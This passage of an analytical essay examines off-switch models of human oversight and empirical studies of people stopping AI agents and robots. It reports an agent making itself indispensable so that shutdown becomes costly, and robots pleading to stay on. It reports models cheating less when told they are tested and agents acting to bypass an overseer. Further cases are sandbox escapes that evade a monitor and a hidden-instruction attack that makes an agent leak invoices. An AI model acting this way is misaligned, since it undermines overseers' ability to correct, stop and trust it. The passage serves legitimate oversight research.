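Even if an agent is obedient and the human is vigilant, the agent can arrange matters so that nobody wants to switch it off. Suppose the agent that runs the electricity network rebuilds it so that only the agent can operate it. Letting the agent continue is now worth −60 to the human, and switching it off is worth −100. A vigilant human need not ask it to stop, though it would obey if she did. The agent is also non-obstructive, because −60 is better than −100, but the human would have been better off if it had never run.

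Carey and Everitt include caution in their definition to exclude such an agent, whose U_off is far below zero, but their condition applies only to the average. Suppose the agent becomes indispensable in one case out of ten, with the payoffs just given. In the other nine, switching it off is worth 12 because of the good it has already done. E[U_off] is then 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 12 = 0.8, so the agent meets the condition. She is still guaranteed to benefit on average, but in one case out of ten, using the off-switch would do her great harm. A designer who wanted to prevent this would have to require caution in each situation separately.

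The definition also allows manipulation unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Since the agent does more good than harm overall, a vigilant human would not stop it.

A designer can't apply these definitions directly, because vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility. If the designer could write that down, the agent could maximise it, and the human's instructions would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations: AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, agents trained to explain the consequences of their proposals, tools that detect lying, and penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, since their theorem requires vigilance with certainty.

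### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes making the agent wait even when it gains nothing by waiting. His agent has five utilities, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping her off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent adds them up, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh deference.

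The deference utility is 1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. Let B be the largest gain or loss the task can bring, and let α₁ to α₅ be the five weights. Nayebi requires, among other conditions, that

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅.

Suppose B is 100 and the weights are 600, 400, 300, 250 and 1. If an agent is certain that its action is worth 100 and that the human will wrongly block it, the agent loses 100 by waiting. But acting at once would lower its deference score by 1,200, so it waits.

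Such an agent waits for any p-rational human, whatever that human knows. This removes the problem of fully updated deference, because the agent has a reason to wait even when it has nothing to learn from the human. It also removes the odd effects of private information that Garber and colleagues found. But the agent will now wait just as readily for the toddler in the autonomous car.

How good the outcome is therefore depends on her judgement. Suppose half of the proposals are worth 10 and half are worth −100, and she is right 90 per cent of the time. Waiting for her is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = −0.5. An agent that maximised her payoff would switch itself off, but Nayebi's agent waits. If she stopped every harmful action but still blocked a tenth of the good ones, waiting would be worth 4.5.

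Nayebi proves that an agent can meet his standard for accepting correction and still do harm on average. To show that his own agent benefits the human, he assumes that she is vigilant and that shutting down is worth at least zero on average, and then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. His ranking makes the agent obey, but it helps her to be vigilant only by making the agent tell her the truth.

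He also extends the results to agents that learn the five utilities imperfectly. In a single round, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors. Over many rounds, the guarantee of benefit is much weaker, because it applies only if the agent's expected task utility in every safe situation is at least as high as the maximum for one round, which hardly any agent could achieve.

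### Several agents and one human

A human who oversees several agents has to know more, because the value of one agent's action may depend on what the others do. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies two agents that each act, wait or switch themselves off, without communicating. The human knows the true utility of every combination but chooses among them with logistic noise.

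They first prove a simple rule for one agent. If its belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait for a logistic human if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ = 1 and β = 1, it waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the main example, each agent controls an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint utility is 0.4 times the first campaign's utility plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, both with σ = 1. If the other agent were off, each would wait, since 0.48 is just below the limit.

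The next table gives the expected payoffs when both agents can choose. The first number in each cell is calculated from the first agent's beliefs, and the second from the second agent's.

| | The second acts | The second waits | The second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| The first waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| The first is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

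If both wait, the first agent can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. The second then does better by acting too, with an expected payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both agents end up bypassing the manager, although each would expect more if both waited. If an agent waits, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent believes would lose money. Acting first prevents that.

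Waiting can lower the expected payoff only because the manager makes mistakes. If she always chose the best combination, waiting would just give her more options. The agents' disagreement does harm because neither can rely on her to resolve it correctly.

Agrawal and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the joint utility is the sum of the separate utilities. An agent that would wait on its own then also waits in a group of any size. Small departures from a plain sum can break this result. Suppose that running both agents' actions adds a bonus of 0.15 and that one agent expects 0.4 from its own action. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so the first agent acts without asking.

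When the total utility is the sum of each action's utility, the human can judge each action separately. Otherwise she has to compare combinations, and ten agents that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations. Agrawal and colleagues assume she knows the utility of each one, so their model probably understates how hard the comparison would be for a real overseer.

### Predicting an agent from tests

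Vigilance depends on what the agent will actually do, including after the human decides whether to switch it off. She can learn something about this by testing the agent, provided that it behaves the same way in real work as in tests.

A small experiment suggests that some recent models may behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

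A gap of that size could reverse a human's decision. If allowing a cheating run is nine times as bad as stopping an honest one, she should stop the agent when the probability of cheating is above 10 per cent. If she relied on a test that the agent could tell was a test, she would estimate the probability at 7 per cent and let the agent run. At the true rate of 34 per cent, she should stop it.

A model may also suspect a test without being told, or notice that it is being watched. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what AISI has learned about oversight from examining advanced models before their release. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. A model that usually suspected a test would leave little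 evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing. If it suspected a test in 95 per cent of 1,000 runs, for example, only 50 runs would provide that evidence. The results would not necessarily be misleading, though, because the model might be just as suspicious during real work and behave the same way there.

The human could instead watch the agent as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the figures 凤凰网科技 gives, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. An overseer who relies on an agent's written reasoning to foresee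 its actions may therefore see less of its planning.

AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so about 16 per cent of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

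## How people use stop controls in practice

Measuring a person's shutdown policy directly requires knowing how much each of the agent's proposals is worth to that person. Existing studies are less direct. Psychologists have asked people to switch off robots, and developers and security researchers have recorded which actions by software agents people approve.

### Switching off a robot

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), 49 people each played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The robot made either clever or useless suggestions and was either polite or pushy. Participants knew beforehand that they would have to switch it off and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When they were told to switch it off, the robot begged each of them to leave it on.

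All 38 people in the final analysis switched it off, but some took much longer than others.

| Average time to switch off | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Useless suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

Each average comes from only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. Because the robot begged in every condition, the experiment can't show what difference the begging made.

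In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot was chatty and personal with some participants and strictly businesslike with others. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot objected, saying it was scared it would not wake up again.

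Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. The robot's conversational style had no significant effect on this choice. People who switched the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. They hesitated longest when a businesslike robot objected, taking 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to cause more hesitation, and suggest that an emotional plea from such a mechanical robot confused people. The result also fits poorly with Bartneck and colleagues' finding that people hesitate longer over an agreeable robot.

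Nobody spared the robot in the first experiment, but almost a third of participants did in the second. Differences in the robots, tasks and instructions may explain this. Bartneck and colleagues gave participants an order, while Horstmann and colleagues gave them an option, and some of those who left the robot on said they did so because they had that option.

Later studies extend these results but don't repeat them exactly. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) examined how people's attitudes affect their response to a robot that asks to stay on. In a review of such experiments in *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) report that people who liked robots were more likely to grant the request. They also had 40 students switch off an industrial robot arm. When its motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, most students described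 the arm as having died. When it first folded itself up slowly, most said it had gone to sleep, and they rated it as more likeable and intelligent.

### When the agent's manner matters

In the models, the human's probability of pressing depends on U or on her estimate of U. Horstmann and colleagues' robot was equally useful whether or not it objected, yet the objection raised the share of people who left it on from 2 to 30 per cent. To describe this, the policy needs another variable for the agent's manner. The simplest way is to add a constant a to U in the logistic policy whenever the agent pleads:

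π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U + a)/β)).

The odds of leaving the robot on were 13 to 30 with the objection and 1 to 41 without it. The ratio of these odds is about 18, and ln 18 is about 2.9, so a is about 2.9β. This estimate is rough because only one person left the robot on without the objection, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.8β to 5β. With β = 2, pleading would raise the chance that she allows an action worth −10 from 0.7 to 11 per cent.

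Whether she is making a mistake depends on why she gave in. Some participants felt sorry for the robot. If its distress matters to them, switching it off has a lower payoff, and U has changed. Others were afraid of doing something wrong, so they may have treated the objection as evidence about the consequences. The plea may instead have affected participants without changing their values or beliefs, which would make it a pure bias.

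If this reluctance to switch off the agent is a bias, it works like the politeness of the hotel guest who couldn't refuse a mildly bad booking. The overseer becomes more willing to let actions through but no better at judging them, so she allows more harmful actions as well as more good ones. An agent that shares her payoff would have no reason to plead for an action it believed to be bad, but an agent with other goals would, and it could do so without tampering with the switch. Carey and Everitt's condition that the human must remain vigilant around the agent would rule out such behaviour, but a condition requiring only that the agent obey would not.

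The overseer's hesitation also matters if the agent keeps working until she presses the off switch. In the models, switching off is instantaneous, but participants in Bartneck and colleagues' study took 23 seconds longer to switch off the clever, polite robot than the useless, pushy one.

### Approvals and interruptions

Millions of people now decide when to stop software agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before actions such as running a command, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions.

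Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but also two others. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and an agent that runs without pausing has more time in each turn to do something worth interrupting.

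Stepping in later works only if the human can still repair the damage. At present they usually can, since only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on Anthropic's public API appeared irreversible, by Claude's own classification.

Interruptions are also ambiguous, and an agent that treated every one as evidence of a harmful action would often be wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

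Users express most of their disagreement without interrupting the agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns but pushed back after about 46 per cent of their prompts, usually by correcting the agent once it had finished.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suggests that many of them click through by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because it mixes the human's policy with the quality of the proposals. If a share q of proposals is harmful, then

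approval rate = (1 − q) × (share of safe proposals she allows) + q × (share of harmful ones she allows).

Very different people can have an approval rate of 97 per cent.

| Overseer | Proposals that are harmful | Harmful ones she stops | Safe ones she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0 |
| Presses at random | any share | 3% | 3% |
| Careful | 1% | 90% | 2.1% |
| Careless | 1% | 14% | 2.9% |

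When one proposal in a hundred is harmful, stopping every harmful action instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, so they are willing to say no. This makes it more plausible that they pay less attention to single commands. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement, and rejecting one may only mean that the user wants the task done differently. The 97 per cent also excludes actions that users no longer review. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

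To tell whether people approve an agent's requests because the requests are good or because they aren't paying attention, a researcher needs to know which requests were harmful. Independent reviewers could grade a random sample of the approved and refused requests, but the sample would have to be large if harm is rare. A quicker method is to plant harmful requests among the real ones and count how many of them people stop. The researcher should also plant unusual but harmless requests, because otherwise a person who refuses anything odd will look vigilant. Changing the share of harmful requests would then show whether people adjust to it, and so whether they approve requests unread because the agent has been reliable or out of habit.

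### Planting dangerous commands

In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which the company was about to make the default for most users, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

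The testers and the automated check also tended to miss the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the check let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so human review at this level of attention would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they refused 13.6 per cent of harmless commands too, they couldn't tell harmful commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3 per cent, as users do in ordinary work, their sensitivity d′ was about 0.8. They also worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so people may do better when their own work could be damaged.

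Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of error in 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of the excessive actions and 5.9 per cent of the necessary ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8.

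A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people judge requests. If only 1 per cent of the actions had been excessive and people had judged them just as well, they would have approved 93.6 per cent of all requests, close to the first figure for Claude Code.

Their decisions also depended strongly on the action, as the models assume. Only 21 per cent allowed the assistant to post publicly that they were travelling, and 35 per cent let it read their private messages, but 88 per cent let it call the airport to confirm a flight. "Excessive" here means outside the assigned task, and many people may still have wanted the call. If so, U was positive and allowing it was no mistake.

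Another 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but this did not lead to closer scrutiny. They approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every prompt. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited some of the group that set rules later.

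### Estimating a policy from data

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies agent requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request alone doesn't reveal the problem.

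Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. The simplest interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated the action's consequences and linked them to the relevant steps.

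These results are enough to estimate a simple policy. Take the probit policy of someone with a noisy estimate of U, where τ is the standard deviation of her error and t is the lowest estimate she allows:

π(U) = Φ((U − t)/τ).

The study doesn't assign utilities, so let safe requests be worth 10 and harmful ones −10. With the plain interface, people allowed 110 of 120 safe requests and 66 of 120 harmful ones. Applying the inverse of Φ to these shares gives

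(10 − t)/τ = 1.38 and (−10 − t)/τ = 0.13.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 20/τ = 1.26 (before rounding), so τ is about 16 and t is about −12. The same calculation works for the other interfaces.

| Interface | Harmful stopped | Safe stopped | Median time | Noise τ | Cut-off t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s | 15.9 | −12.0 |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 s | 13.8 | −7.7 |
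| Instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 s | 12.5 | −4.3 |
| Stated consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 s | 11.3 | −2.1 |

Better interfaces went with both less noise and a stricter cut-off. People caught more harmful requests because of the stricter cut-off. If the noise had fallen to 11.3 but the cut-off had stayed at −12, they would have stopped only 43 per cent of harmful requests, because a typical one would still have looked acceptable. A rational human would also tighten her cut-off as her information improved. If she expects most requests to be safe, her cut-off is proportional to τ², so it should move from −12 to about −6. The participants tightened theirs by more than this, perhaps because the user's instructions reminded them what to look for.

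These estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for τ with the plain interface would run from about 12 to 23 even if every decision were independent. Hossain and colleagues are also cautious about their main comparison, which is between the last two interfaces. After adjustment, stating the consequence reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

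An agent could use such rates to decide whether to ask. If people's error rates don't vary with the stakes, an agent inclined to act does better by asking first when the expected harm divided by the expected gain (L/G) exceeds the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. This threshold is 19 per cent for both the plain interface and the best one, since people who stopped more harmful requests also blocked more safe ones. It is 10 per cent for the people in Yan's study who approved each action. In Russell's original hotel example, L/G is 44 per cent, so the agent would ask any of these people. If the agent were 90 per cent sure about the hotel, L/G would be about 1 per cent and it would act without asking.

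The estimates of τ and t have several limitations. They depend on the utilities chosen. If harmful requests were assigned a utility of −100, τ would be about 87 for the same decisions. The noise in the formula is partly ignorance, since the plain interface didn't show the evidence people needed, and partly disagreement, since the data combine 20 people per interface. A single τ can't represent the effects of fatigue or the agent's manner. Half of the requests were harmful, so people who rarely see harmful requests might use a more lenient cut-off.

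The most serious gap concerns very harmful actions. The data cover only two utilities, one positive and one negative, so several policies fit them perfectly. The probit curve fitted to the plain interface predicts that people would allow an action worth −100 about once in 60 million times, while a logistic curve fitted to the same decisions predicts once in 16,000. If the chance of error is the same for all harmful actions, they would allow it 55 per cent of the time. Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. They had little at stake, but they look much more like people who haven't read the request than people who have weighed it and misjudged it slightly.
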